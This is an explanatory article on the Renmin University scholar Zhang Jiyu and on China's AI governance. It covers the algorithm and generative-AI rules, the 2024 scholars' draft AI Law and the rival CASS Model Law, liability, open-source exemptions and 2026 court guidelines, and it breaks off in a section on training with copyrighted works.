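# Zhang Jiyu and the Scholars' Draft Artificial Intelligence Law of China

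## Zhang Jiyu and China's algorithm rules before the 2024 draft

Zhang Jiyu (张吉豫) is a legal scholar at Renmin University of China in Beijing who writes on copyright, online platforms and the governance of algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI). China regulates AI through a series of rules on particular technologies and has no general AI law. The national legislature put AI legislation on its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

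Academics have also written drafts. On 16 March 2024, Zhang Linghan, Yang Jianjun and five other experts released a 96-article proposal, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, subtitled "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars". This text (the scholars' draft) has no official status. Zhang Jiyu is not one of the seven, but is easily confused with the group's leader, Zhang Linghan (张凌寒) of China University of Political Science and Law, who has the same surname and works in the same field.

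### Zhang Jiyu's posts and research

Zhang Jiyu works at Renmin University's Law School and its Future Rule of Law Institute (未来法治研究院), according to the byline of Zhang's *赋能型人工智能治理的理念确立与机制构建* (2024), which argues for "enabling AI governance". The Ministry of Science and Technology funded the article through a national project on new-generation AI, and the Ministry of Education through a major project in philosophy and social science, both dating from 2022. These grants show official interest in the research but do not amount to a role in drafting a law.

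Zhang Jiyu's publications range from legal theory to fairly technical questions about platforms. In 2022 Zhang published an article on the basic concepts of "digital jurisprudence". Zheng Xi (2025) cites it among recent work on the legal questions raised by digital technology in *数字时代刑事诉讼理论研究的转型*, a study of criminal procedure in the digital age. Two other articles, on the copyright duties of platforms that host or recommend users' content, contain Zhang's account of algorithm governance. They appeared in the same years that China adopted its rules on algorithms.

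### The rules in force by 2023

China's regulation of AI began with recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which videos, articles, products or search results a person sees. According to Zhang Linghan's *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), the worries were information bubbles, manipulation of public opinion, unfair competition, opaque decisions and price discrimination. Chinese commentators call the last of these 大数据杀熟, meaning that a platform uses what it knows about its regular customers to charge them more. A Chinese commentary translated by CSIS, a Washington think tank, identifies the E-Commerce Law and the Consumer Protection Law as the first legal responses.

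The Personal Information Protection Law of August 2021 went further. Article 24 requires anyone who uses personal information for automated decisions to make those decisions transparent, and gives individuals the right to ask for an explanation when a decision has a major effect on their interests. An Jincheng (2023), in *算法透明层次论*, a study of the levels of algorithmic transparency, finds Article 24 too general to answer the key questions. "Transparency" can mean that engineers can inspect a model, or that an ordinary user gets a usable reason afterwards, and these call for different techniques. An also finds that the transparency rules as a whole shift between firm duties and softer guidance, and proposes sorting them into separate tiers.

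A month after the law passed, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and eight other departments issued a guiding opinion on algorithms. It set a target of building a complete governance structure in about three years. According to China Justice Observer, a website on Chinese law, the opinion stresses the responsibility of companies and the self-regulation of industry bodies, while the authorities monitor risks, evaluate security and promote filing. Filing means registering an algorithm with the regulator rather than obtaining a licence in advance.

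Binding rules on specific technologies followed quickly. The first were the provisions on recommendation algorithms, which four departments issued on 4 January 2022 and which took effect that March. Three of their requirements affect users and companies most directly:

- Filing. A provider whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people must register within ten working days of starting the service (Article 24). It submits, among other things, the type of algorithm and a report assessing its own security.
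- User choice. Providers must offer an option that does not rely on a person's individual characteristics, or a convenient way to switch recommendations off (Article 17). Users must also be able to select or delete the tags that the system attaches to them.
- Pricing. Sellers may not use algorithms to give consumers unreasonably different prices or terms on the basis of their preferences or buying habits (Article 21). The word "unreasonably" leaves room for ordinary discounts and also for argument.

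The deep synthesis provisions, which date from late 2022 and took effect in January 2023, cover software that generates or alters text, images, sound and video. They rely mainly on labelling. Providers must embed a technical mark in the output and add a visible label where the content could mislead the public, as with a synthetic voice or a swapped face. A provider whose tool edits faces or voices must also prompt users to get consent from the person concerned. Zhang Linghan describes the service provider as the "regulatory nexus" of this system, responsible for labelling content, correcting misinformation, filing its algorithms, and managing the technology suppliers upstream and the users downstream.

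The next rules were the interim measures on generative AI, in force from August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in China, but not to in-house research and development. Providers are responsible for the content their systems produce, and must train on data from lawful sources without infringing intellectual property. Services that can shape public opinion need both a security assessment and a filing. Zhang Linghan points out that the measures focus on services, especially the content they produce, and leave room to develop the underlying models.

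She regards the whole sequence as a method in which regulators wait for a concrete problem, write a narrow rule for the application that causes it, and build the next rule on the last. This is a fair description of what happened, though she has advised on several of China's AI and data rules and favours the approach. Speed was clearly one of its advantages. It is harder to say whether the rules changed much for users. In *算法悖论与制度因应*, Xu Ke and Cheng Hua (2022) ran a large survey of how Chinese users perceive algorithms. They note that most research on the subject at the time consisted of legal argument with little data. Respondents were highly concerned about the risks but often acted in ways that contradicted this concern, and many weighed the risks against the convenience of recommendations. An option to turn off recommendations does little for people who worry about an algorithm but keep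 using it. Xu Ke and Cheng Hua therefore recommend moving from transparency towards "algorithm literacy", and building good conduct into companies' business processes.

### Zhang Jiyu on algorithms that enforce the law

Zhang Jiyu's *Jurisprudential Foundation of the Algorithmic Enforcement and Regulation of Law* (2022) examines algorithms that apply the law, whereas the recommendation provisions treat algorithms as something the law must control. The paper uses copyright as its example because automated enforcement arrived there earlier than in other fields.

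The older arrangement was a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. A platform is not liable for a user's infringing upload if it takes the copy down when the rights holder complains, and it has no duty to search for copies beforehand. Zhang Jiyu describes a gradual worldwide departure from this arrangement in three ways: platforms adopted detection software voluntarily, courts imposed heavier liability on them, and legislators revised the principles behind the statutes. All three push platforms towards checking uploads in advance.

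Software then makes what used to be a legal judgment. A filter that blocks a video in effect treats it as infringing before any judge or official has seen it, even though the user may have had a lawful reason for including the material. Zhang Jiyu still calls automated enforcement "essential and meaningful" and does not conclude that it should stop, but asks for a balance between algorithmic power, public power and private rights. Zhang also calls for the lawful and efficient flow of information, support for the sharing and gig economies, and social governance that involves many parties.

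Besides a duty to filter, the article proposes a credible system for certifying who owns a work and what its copyright status is (its keywords include a copyright blockchain). This would address a basic weakness of filters, which can match two files but cannot identify who holds the rights in either. The article also proposes online dispute resolution by a panel, which would let users challenge filtering results.

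In a later article, *Duty of Care of Algorithmic Recommendation Service Providers for Copyright Protection*, Zhang Jiyu and Wang Saifei (2025) place more of the burden on companies. They reject "technological neutrality" as the starting point for liability and replace it with a principle of "digital for good". They argue that platforms have a key role in preventing infringement, and that a service that recommends content owes, under specific conditions, more care than the notice-and-takedown procedure requires. To balance this, users should get effective notification, an efficient appeal process and a right to ask for the restoration of content.

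Together, the two articles divide the work roughly as follows. The state provides a framework that combines law with technology. Companies prevent harm, to a standard that depends on the technology available in their industry. Technical measures detect infringement and certify ownership. The public takes part mainly as users who can contest a decision.

Much of this is consistent with the rules China adopted. Both place most duties on the service provider, and the recommendation provisions also require providers to set up channels for user appeals and public complaints (Article 22). The difference is in emphasis. Filing, security assessment and risk monitoring are matters between a company and its regulator, and the user is mostly a beneficiary. Zhang Jiyu gives more attention to disputes between users and platforms, and to institutions, such as a panel or a register of rights, that could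 settle them without leaving everything to the platform's own software.

There is little sign of direct influence in either direction. The 2022 article is dated 23 November 2022, more than eight months after the recommendation provisions took effect. Zhang Jiyu appeals to "co-construction, co-governance and sharing", and Article 13 of the scholars' draft calls for "diversified co-governance" under government leadership. This similarity is weak evidence of influence, because the first phrase is a standard Communist Party formula for social governance that Chinese writers of many persuasions use.

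### The 2023 legislative plan and the expert drafts

Ministries and agencies issued all three sets of rules as departmental rules, which rank below statutes and the regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. They cannot create new licences, and their penalties are modest. The top fine in the recommendation provisions is 100,000 yuan, about 14,000 US dollars. A statute from the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee could create licences, set higher fines, and settle who pays when an AI system causes harm.

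The State Council took a first step towards an AI law in June 2023, when its annual legislative work plan listed an "Artificial Intelligence Law" among the drafts it was preparing to send to the Standing Committee. The listing did not fix a text or a date. The law firm Akin, in *Scholar-Recommended AI Law Published For Consideration* (2024), described the timetable as uncertain because the legal issues were complex.

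The plan changed the question for academics. Hu Ming and Hong Tao (2024) argue in *我国人工智能立法的模式选择与制度展开* that research should move from whether to legislate to how. They compare a single unified law with a set of separate laws and recommend a middle course, in which a basic law is supplemented by separate laws on industry promotion and technical standards.

*Regulating AI in China* (McLellan, Leung and Qu, 2024) describes two groups of policy-oriented academics who went straight to drafting and responded to the State Council with competing texts. A team under Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) was first, with the CASS Model Law in August 2023. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) presents it in English as an unofficial scholars' draft. The Scholars' Draft followed seven months later.

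Scholars usually produce two or three drafts before an important Chinese law passes, according to Global Times, a state-run newspaper that covered the release of the scholars' draft. The legislature doesn't have to adopt these drafts or respond to them. Any influence they have probably comes through the experts who write them, who also advise the officials writing the official text. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reports that government advisers on AI legislation helped write the second CASS Model Law. Global Times reports that everyone in the group behind the scholars' draft had taken part in legislative work before.

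The drafts also helped make support for legislation the mainstream view among scholars, according to an editor's note to Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan and colleagues' *人工智能法* (2024), a journal forum on whether an AI law is necessary and feasible. The note adds that the law's aims, structure and specific rules remained in dispute.

### Who wrote the scholars' draft

The Digital Rule of Law Institute, part of East China University of Political Science and Law, posted the draft on its WeChat account. The English translation, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists the members of the drafting group with their institutions:

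- Zhang Linghan, China University of Political Science and Law
- Yang Jianjun, Northwest University of Political Science and Law
- Cheng Ying, China Academy of Information and Communications Technology
- Zhao Jingwu, Beihang University
- Han Xuzhi, East China University of Political Science and Law
- Zheng Zhifeng, Southwest University of Political Science and Law
- Xu Xiaoben, Zhongnan University of Economics and Law

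On a staff page first posted in 2022 and since updated, China University of Political Science and Law names Zhang Linghan as the group's lead expert. The list includes nobody from Renmin University, and the translation's note on authorship mentions no advisers or discussants.

Akin attributes the draft to seven law schools "with support from other universities", which leaves a little room for wider involvement. Calling all seven law schools is slightly off, since the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology is a research institute. Akin does not name the other universities, so the remark is not evidence that Renmin University took part, let alone Zhang Jiyu. Zhang Jiyu is also absent from the 2024 journal forum, where six of the seven drafters wrote alongside Zhou Hui, the leader of the rival project.

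## What the March 2024 draft would require of AI developers and providers

The scholars' draft covers AI in general, whereas the rules in force by 2023 each cover one technology. Zhang Linghan and colleagues define AI as technology that uses computers to simulate intelligent human behaviour for purposes such as prediction, recommendation, decision-making or generating content (Article 94). The draft assigns duties to developers, who build AI products and services; to providers, who offer them; and to users. A company that trains a model and sells access to it is both a developer and a provider.

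### How the draft sorts AI

Under Article 61, the state grades AI by its importance to economic and social development and by the harm it could do to national security, the public interest or the rights of individuals and organisations. Government departments write the grading standards and revise them as the technology and its uses change. The draft itself defines only one grade, critical AI, and Article 50 lists what belongs in it:

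- AI applied to critical information infrastructure, such as power grids and payment systems
- AI that significantly affects a person's life, freedom or dignity
- foundation models (large models trained on broad data, on which other products are built) that have reached "a certain level" of computing power, parameters and scale of use
- anything else that laws and administrative regulations add

The entry on foundation models contains no figures. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, called the criteria for critical AI vague. The vagueness seems at least partly deliberate. In the drafters' 2024 journal forum, Zhang Linghan argues that adjustable grades avoid uniform controls and let regulation keep up with the technology. Her article *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (2024) ("What kind of AI law does China need?") recommends a law written as general principles,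 which legislators would complete gradually. A number fixed in a statute would go out of date quickly, but until the departments publish their own standards, a developer cannot tell from the law whether its model is critical.

A separate chapter has short rules for nine fields, including courts, medicine, news and self-driving vehicles. Some of these rules limit how much people may rely on AI. For example, judges, officials and doctors may use an AI decision only as a reference (Articles 69, 70 and 72).

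### Duties of every developer and provider

Articles 41 to 49 apply to AI systems of every grade. The most important duty is to carry out a security risk assessment before release (Article 42). The assessment must cover possible bias, the effects on the public interest and individual rights, whether any legally required ethics review took place, and whether the company's protective measures match the risk. The company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else. It must keep the report for at least three years and repeat the assessment after any significant change to the product. Article 42 does not require the company to send the report to a regulator or specify any result that would prevent release. For ordinary AI, the assessment is therefore mainly a record that inspectors can demand later.

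Once the product is in use, developers and providers must check regularly for vulnerabilities, monitor for attacks in real time and keep logs. They may match these measures to the size and likelihood of the risk, the state of the technology and the cost (Article 41). They must deal with security incidents immediately and report major ones promptly (Article 43). If they insure their AI, the insurer may inspect its safety where the contract allows, and may raise the premium or end the contract if they neglect safety (Article 44).

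Developers must improve the accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data and deal with any prohibited information they find in it (Article 45). Providers must explain what their product is for, and if they find a user breaking the law, they must act, for instance by warning the user or cutting off the service, and report to the regulator (Article 46). They must also take measures against false and harmful content (Article 47). Every provider must put an invisible identifier in its product's content, and a visible one where the public might be confused (Article 48).

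Providers also have duties to the people their systems affect. A person whose rights an AI system may significantly affect can ask for an explanation, reject a decision made solely by AI, and have the decision made again with human participation (Article 35).

Much of this, especially the labelling, carries over from the earlier rules. The larger change is in scope. Han Xuzhi, one of the drafters, points out in the forum that those rules dealt with online services because that was what the internet regulator oversaw, and says that an AI law should also cover products such as surgical robots and self-driving cars.

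Article 49 requires a licence only where another law or administrative regulation does. Under the draft, most companies could therefore release a product without prior approval.

### A chatbot that becomes critical AI

Under Articles 51 to 57, developers and providers of critical AI must also plan, build and operate protective measures together with the system, give priority to secure and trustworthy equipment, and report mergers and closures. To illustrate the other duties, suppose a company has trained its own foundation model and wants to offer it to the public as a chatbot.

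The company, like any other, carries out the Article 42 assessment, labels its output and opens the service. The 2023 measures on generative AI would presumably still require a security assessment and a filing, since the draft does not repeal them.

A government department may decide that a company's model is critical AI after the company's chatbot has gained users. The draft sets no deadline for the department to examine a new model. Once notified, the company has seven working days to register on a national AI supervision platform and file. The department then has 30 working days to record the filing or ask for more material (Article 53). The service can stay open in the meantime.

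It is unclear which department would send the notice. Article 59 leaves supervision to existing State Council departments, each within its own field, and Article 58 adds a national mechanism to coordinate them. A general chatbot does not fall within any one department's field. In the forum, the drafter Cheng Ying cites a British government white paper on this problem and recommends that the law leave room for institutional reform.

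The company now sets up a dedicated security body and names a person responsible for AI protection, whose contact details it publishes (Article 52). At least once a year it assesses the model's security risks, corrects the problems and reports to the regulator (Article 54). If it finds a risk between assessments, it has to tell users (Article 55). Regulators also assess critical AI regularly or commission outside certification, test products at random, and organise emergency drills (Article 62). These checks are probably the most valuable part of the system, because the company can do the yearly assessment entirely by itself.

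Then an update causes the chatbot to reveal other users' private conversations on a large scale. The company must activate its emergency plan at once, take remedial measures and report promptly (Article 56). It may interrupt the service if necessary, but must resume it promptly once the risk is gone. Later rules would set how many hours "promptly" allows and which incidents count as major.

Investigators can question the people involved, copy records and inspect premises (Article 65). A regulator can also suspend the business as a penalty for a serious violation (Article 82). The draft does not explicitly allow a regulator to shut down a model simply because the model is dangerous, although the emergency plans that regulators write under Article 63 might allow it.

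### General AI and unreleased models

Article 77, the part of the draft closest to the debate about advanced AI, requires developers of general AI to ensure safety and trustworthiness "through value alignment and other technical means". Value alignment means training a system so that its behaviour follows human values and intentions. Developers must also regularly assess the system's safety based on its risks and capabilities, report the results to the regulator, and improve the system's transparency and explainability.

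Article 94 defines general AI as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that can be applied in multiple fields. The Chinese term can also mean "artificial general intelligence", which in English usually implies something comparable to a human mind, but the definition does not require this. A chatbot that translates, writes code and answers medical questions would arguably qualify, and even a fairly small model might.

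Article 77 covers many systems but sets few requirements that a regulator could check. It has no capability threshold for stricter treatment. The draft does not say how often "regular" means, list dangerous abilities to test for, define a failing result or provide a power to halt development after one. A regulator could argue that a developer with a bad result had failed to "ensure" safety, and treat this as a violation. But it would be relying on a general clause, and could act only after the problem had appeared.

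Some experts were proposing stricter rules at the time. AI Safety in China reports that less than a week before the draft's release, Chinese and Western experts met in Beijing and signed a statement on red lines for AI, including autonomous replication and helping to develop weapons. They proposed that governments register training runs above certain thresholds. Article 53 of the draft requires providers to register, so registration would not reveal a model that is still in training.

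It is less clear whether the draft covers a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) that its developer has not released. Article 95 excludes "AI scientific research activities" without defining them. Han Xuzhi, who gives the fullest explanation in the forum, distinguishes research from development. On Han's reading, the law covers development aimed at an AI product or service if the result eventually reaches third parties or the public, but not pure research that produces no product or service. Han argues that without the exemption, many university laboratories would have to meet duties such as risk assessment and data quality, which would hold back innovation.

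On this reading, whether the law applies depends on what the company plans to do with the model. If it plans a release, the law already applies during training, including the security duties of Article 41 and all of Article 77, though the pre-release assessment is not yet due. If the company keeps the model for its own work, such as writing code or running experiments, the law probably does not apply, because no product reaches anyone outside. The text isn't conclusive, because it exempts personal use only for natural persons, and a company that uses a model internally is arguably doing more than research.

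Companies also change their plans. Under Han's test, the law would have covered a project from the start if it began as research and ended as a product, but a regulator could not have known this during training.

The rules on critical AI may not cover an unreleased model either. In the English translation, Article 50 lists compute, parameters "and" scale of use, and an unreleased model may have hardly any users. AI Safety in China paraphrases the same list with "or", and Zhang Linghan describes the category in the forum as foundation models that reach a certain level of capability. Either of these descriptions could include an unreleased model, unless the research exemption excluded it.

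Research outside the draft's scope would still face other controls. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes later AI ethics review measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees to review projects before they proceed. Certain high-risk projects also need a further expert review. The review process could catch an internal frontier project if the committee is willing to object to its employer's plans.

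China's existing system already exempts research. Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025) reports on a paper in *Science*, by a team led from Tongji University Law School, which concluded that the system had encouraged open-source innovation while keeping safety risks under control. But the exemption Xinhua describes is for academic use, which differs from a company's internal use of a powerful model.

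### The EU's four risk levels

The European Parliament adopted the EU AI Act days before the scholars' draft appeared. Cheng Ying told Global Times that the EU had taken a traditional approach of comprehensive, strict regulation that departed from industrial practice. The EU law sets four risk levels, bans some applications, and has a high-risk class covering eight areas. Cheng said the Chinese draft regulates only critical AI and limits what counts as critical.

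Cheng's own essay in the forum weakens the contrast. In it, Cheng acknowledges that most of the EU law's obligations apply only to high-risk AI, and that its rules for general-purpose models concentrate on those with systemic risk. The general duties in the Chinese draft have no such threshold, so the draft may well be stricter than the EU law for low-risk products. For example, the maker of a harmless photo filter would have to assess its risks before release, keep the report for three years and mark the output, unless the filter was free and open-source.

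The lack of outright bans is a clearer difference, and not all the drafters seem to favour it. Yang Jianjun writes in the forum that the law should prohibit certain evaluations of individuals based on biometric data such as faces or fingerprints, and should prevent social scoring and the detection of emotions at work and in education. The draft instead allows biometric processing that has a specific purpose and sufficient necessity (Article 74), and social credit scoring that does not infringe equal access to public services or other rights (Article 76). With a ban, a company would know in advance what was prohibited, but under these tests it makes the first judgment itself and a regulator may later disagree.

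### Licensing in the CASS Model Law

The rival CASS Model Law relies on control in advance. Its first version, in the English text on DigiChina, creates a "negative list" of AI products and services that need a government permit. It differs from the scholars' draft on most of the points above:

| | Scholars' draft (March 2024) | CASS Model Law 1.0 (August 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-risk AI | Critical AI, which departments identify | Negative list, which the national regulator writes |
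| Entry | Filing within 7 working days of notice | Permit before research, development or provision |
| Other AI | No general filing | Filing within 10 working days of offering the service |
| Scientific research | Exempt | Within the law, and needs a permit if on the list |
| Regulator | Existing departments and a coordination mechanism | New National AI Office |
| Suspension | Penalty for serious violations | Also available when the regulator believes an activity may cause harm |

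To get a permit, an applicant must be a legal person established in China with a Chinese citizen in charge, and must have specialist staff and "safe and controllable" technical measures (Article 25). Providers on the list must ensure that humans can intervene or take over at any time (Article 50). Developers of foundation models must set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise development (Article 43). These provisions address the dangers of models still in development much more directly than Article 77 of the scholars' draft does.

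Zhou Hui, who leads the project, argues in the forum that unclear grading standards disrupt companies' plans and raise their costs, and that a list avoids these problems. But the Model Law does not say what is on the list. Like the Scholars' Draft, it leaves regulators the hardest decision, which is what AI to regulate more strictly. Mingli Shi, a contributor to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, warned that a long or vague list could hold back the technology as much as unclear grading would.

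The National AI Office is meant to prevent what Chinese commentators call "nine dragons governing water", in which several agencies claim authority over the same subject. Mingli Shi doubted that a new office would be enough, because supervision stayed fragmented even after the Personal Information Protection Law authorised the internet regulator to coordinate the other agencies. A new office would therefore need concrete powers, and existing agencies would have to accept limits on theirs. The same doubt applies at least as strongly to the scholars' draft, which creates only a coordination mechanism.

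Later versions of the Model Law kept the list. Version 2.0, of 16 April 2024, came from experts at 20 academies and universities and one company, according to MLex. It reduced the burden outside the list. Zhou Hui explains in the forum that only providers above a certain number of users would have to file, and developers who offered no service would not.

Version 3.0 followed on 29 March 2025. According to AI Safety in China, its main addition on safety was protection for whistleblowers. Article 70 requires developers, providers and users to set up internal reporting channels and government departments to set up their own, and it forbids retaliation. The article covers reports of major harms, security risks and legal violations, such as deliberately distorting the results of a security assessment. This could partly address the problem of unreleased models, because employees learn about them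 long before a regulator does.

### How analysts abroad read the two drafts

Analysts writing in English have mostly seen the scholars' draft as more permissive than the Model Law. Wang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*, contrast a centralised, precautionary Model Law with a flexible scholars' draft that supports innovation. They overstate the difference when they say that compliance obligations begin only after a company's AI is designated critical, since the duties in Articles 41 to 48 apply from the start. AI Safety in China also found that the scholars' draft put development first, but saw "some concern with frontier AI risks" in its rules on critical AI and value alignment.

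Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) identified provisions relevant to frontier safety in both drafts. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI similarly said in an October 2024 talk, *AI Policy in China*, that both had special requirements for AI systems above a certain size, although the scholars' draft never states the size. *The State of AI Safety in China* also reported that the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission, the internet regulator and two ministries attended a meeting that discussed the scholars' draft.

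Commentators in DigiChina's forum disagreed about the Model Law's purpose. Jason Zhou, also of Concordia AI, saw its rules on foundation models and human control as evidence that Chinese and international experts' views on frontier risks were converging. The writer Johanna Costigan praised it for nearly the opposite reason, finding it more useful than Western executives' open letters warning of distant catastrophe. The text supports both readings, since human control and outside supervision help against ordinary failures as well as extreme ones.

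Much of the argument that the drafts are frontier safety measures comes from Concordia AI, which works on frontier safety and organised the Model Law's English translation. When version 3.0 appeared, Concordia welcomed the whistleblower clause in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, but found that the new text had not significantly refined the earlier safety proposals.

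## Liability, training data and copyright in the draft and in Zhang Jiyu's work

Article 85 of the draft law by Zhang Linghan and colleagues has two rules on when a provider must pay compensation for harm caused by its AI system. The provider of an ordinary system must pay if it failed in its duties under the law. The provider of critical AI must pay unless it can prove that it was not at fault.

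### One injury under both rules

Suppose a clinic uses a program to read chest scans. The program misses a woman's tumour, the doctor relies on the result, and her treatment starts six months late and costs an extra 300,000 yuan (about 42,000 US dollars).

If the program is ordinary AI, she must show that it caused the loss and that the company providing it broke a duty, for example by releasing it without a risk assessment (Article 42) or by not telling the clinic about its known weaknesses (Article 33). Her main difficulty would be getting evidence, because Article 35 lets her ask for an explanation but no article lets her see the assessment report, which the company keeps. A company that tested the program properly and disclosed its limits would probably owe her nothing under Article 85, even though the program was wrong.

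If regulators have classed the program as critical AI, which is plausible because it affects patients' lives, she needs to prove only that the program caused her loss. The company can then avoid liability by using its logs, test results and yearly assessments to show that it took proper care, but it would lose if those records were poor. This rule, called presumed fault, is milder than strict liability, under which a company pays however careful it was.

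The wording for ordinary AI requires harm and a breach of duty, but does not expressly require that the breach caused the harm. Under a literal reading, a company that forgot to put an invisible identifier in the scan report would have to pay for the missed tumour. Courts would probably require a causal link.

The clinic may also have to pay. A user who is at fault is liable under Article 86, and Article 72 allows doctors to use an AI decision only as a reference. The woman could also argue that the program was defective. Article 88 lets her claim against the producer and seller, and if the provider is also the producer, she may choose between this law and ordinary product liability law. Product liability law makes a producer pay for a defect regardless of fault, so it would be easier for her to use than either rule in Article 85, provided that a court accepts software as a product and the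 missed tumour as a defect.

If the company knew of a significant safety risk and did nothing, she can claim punitive damages in serious cases (Article 89). The draft sets no amount or multiple for these damages.

### Harm that users cause

Article 87 adapts the safe harbour for online platforms to AI services. A person whose rights a user has infringed, for example with a fake image, can notify the provider, giving initial evidence and proof of identity. The provider must promptly forward the notice to the user and take measures such as blocking prompts or closing the account. If it acts too slowly, it becomes jointly liable for the additional harm, so the victim can collect all of that amount from either the user or the provider. A provider that knew or should have known about the infringement and did nothing is jointly liable even without a notice.

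This procedure lacks the appeal process that Zhang Jiyu and Wang Saifei want for users of recommendation services. Article 87 gives the accused user a warning but no way to object before the provider closes the account. Under Article 40, users can sue a provider that rejects a request to exercise their rights, but a lawsuit is slower and more expensive than an appeal.

For products built on a foundation model, Article 90 puts liability on the companies that develop, provide or use the product. The foundation model's provider shares liability only if it failed to act when it knew or should have known that those companies were breaking the law. If the scan program ran on another company's model, the model's provider would normally owe the patient nothing. The article also requires the foundation model's developer to sign a contract with the product's developer, provider and user on permitted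 uses, risk handling and liability, so large model developers could probably use their bargaining power to pass on more of the risk.

### Fines, insurance and compliance

Unlike compensation, the administrative penalties in Article 82 apply whether or not a violation harmed anyone. A regulator first orders the company to correct the problem, warns it and confiscates any illegal income. A company that refuses to correct the problem faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan. In serious cases the limit rises to 50 million yuan (about 7 million US dollars) or 5% of the previous year's turnover. The draft does not specify which limit applies. For a company with a turnover of 10 billion yuan, 5% is 500 million yuan, ten times the fixed amount.

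The people directly responsible face fines of up to 1 million yuan in serious cases, and regulators may ban them from senior posts for a period. Under Article 84, government bodies that break the law face orders to correct the problem and disciplinary action against officials, but no fines.

Article 93 lets a regulator reduce or waive these penalties if the company has a working compliance system, cooperates with the investigation, corrects the problem and accepts punishment. Developers and providers that admit guilt can get similar leniency in criminal cases. This gives companies a reason to set up internal controls before anything goes wrong. But the draft has no test for whether a system works, so a company could try to qualify with paperwork alone. The leniency does not affect the patient's claim for compensation.

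Insurance could improve her chances of being paid. The draft encourages AI companies to insure themselves but does not require it (Article 26). If the company is insured, Article 91 lets her claim directly from the insurer. If the policy covered 200,000 yuan of her loss, the insurer would pay that and the company would pay the remaining 100,000. The insurer also has a reason to check the program's safety, since Article 44 lets it raise a negligent company's premium. But if the company is bankrupt and uninsured, she may get nothing from it.

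### The court guidelines of September 2026

Chinese courts had to decide AI cases without an AI law. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*, a set of 24 guidelines for judges on disputes involving AI. Sarah Zhao writes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the guidelines are a policy document and create no new law, but carry significant practical authority.

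The court treated liability differently from the scholars' draft. Ordinary fault liability applies unless a statute provides otherwise (Article 3), and no Chinese statute has a category of critical AI. Sun Haoliang (2026), in *规则转译*, explains that even high-risk medical or financial AI only raises the provider's duty of care. In 2026 the patient would therefore have to prove that the company was at fault, however dangerous its program. According to Zhao, the court reasoned that heavier liability could discourage innovation while the industry is at an early stage.

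The rules on evidence reduce the difference. According to Sun, a court can collect evidence that a party cannot obtain, and if a company refuses without good reason to hand over electronic data, the court can presume that the other side's claim is true. A company that hides its logs could lose under both the guidelines and the draft's rule for critical AI. The patient is worse off under the guidelines when the logs are incomplete or unclear, because the doubt counts against her.

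Judges decide whether a company was at fault by weighing factors such as the system's autonomy, its transparency and the precautions that were technically possible. Fang Jianzhong (2026), in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”*, thinks the standard of fault still needs to be easier to apply. The draft would make findings of fault more predictable, since a company could check its conduct against a list of duties.

Physical products are a partial exception. Self-driving cars fall under product liability. In accidents involving driver assistance, the driver, producer and seller share compensation according to their responsibility, or equally if nobody can determine each one's share, as Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University explained to CCTV News in *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026).

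The court's notice procedure is close to Article 87 of the draft and requires the same initial evidence and proof of identity. It goes further by also covering content that a model produces without bad intent from the user, such as a false claim that someone committed a crime. Courts had already reached different results in such cases. *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), from the court system's newspaper, mentions one in which the provider was not liable and another, about an invented criminal charge, in which it was. Under the guidelines, a provider that fails to stop the output promptly after a notice is liable for the harm.

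### Open-source exemptions

Article 95 of the draft exempts free and open-source AI from the entire law. Article 90 releases the provider of an open-source foundation model from joint liability for what others do with it. The draft does not define "open-source", so it is unclear whether a company qualifies by publishing only a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A company that sells a product based on an open model still has all the usual duties, because its product is not free.

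In a commentary on the 2026 guidelines, judges and court officials defend a lower standard for free open-source software. Its developers earn nothing from the licence and generally cannot control what others do with the code, according to An Ranran's (2026) summary in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解*.

But lack of control is also a reason for stricter checks. The provider of a closed chatbot can block a prompt or close an account after a complaint. Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can do neither, and users can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Checks before release are therefore the most useful, but Article 95 removes them, along with the duty to align general AI with human values. The developer of a very capable model could avoid every duty in the law for that model by giving it away.

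The court attached a condition that the draft lacks. Judges may find a developer not liable if it provides code modules free of charge under an open-source licence and publicly explains their functions and security risks. In *最高院出台新规*, the lawyer You Yunting (2026) checked the licences of four leading Chinese open models (DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B). The licences contain standard disclaimers but don't describe risks, so You doubts that they meet the condition.

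The provision does not require the explanation of risks to be in the licence, so a developer could point to its technical reports. It is less certain whether the provision covers a complete model that anyone can run, because it refers to "some code modules" needed to develop AI software. Even if it does, the condition requires developers only to disclose risks, not to reduce them.

### Training on copyrighted works

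Article 24 of the draft would let developers train models on copyrighted material without permission or payment. The use must differ from the original in purpose or function, and must not interfere with the material's normal use or unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Developers must also mark the source conspicuously.

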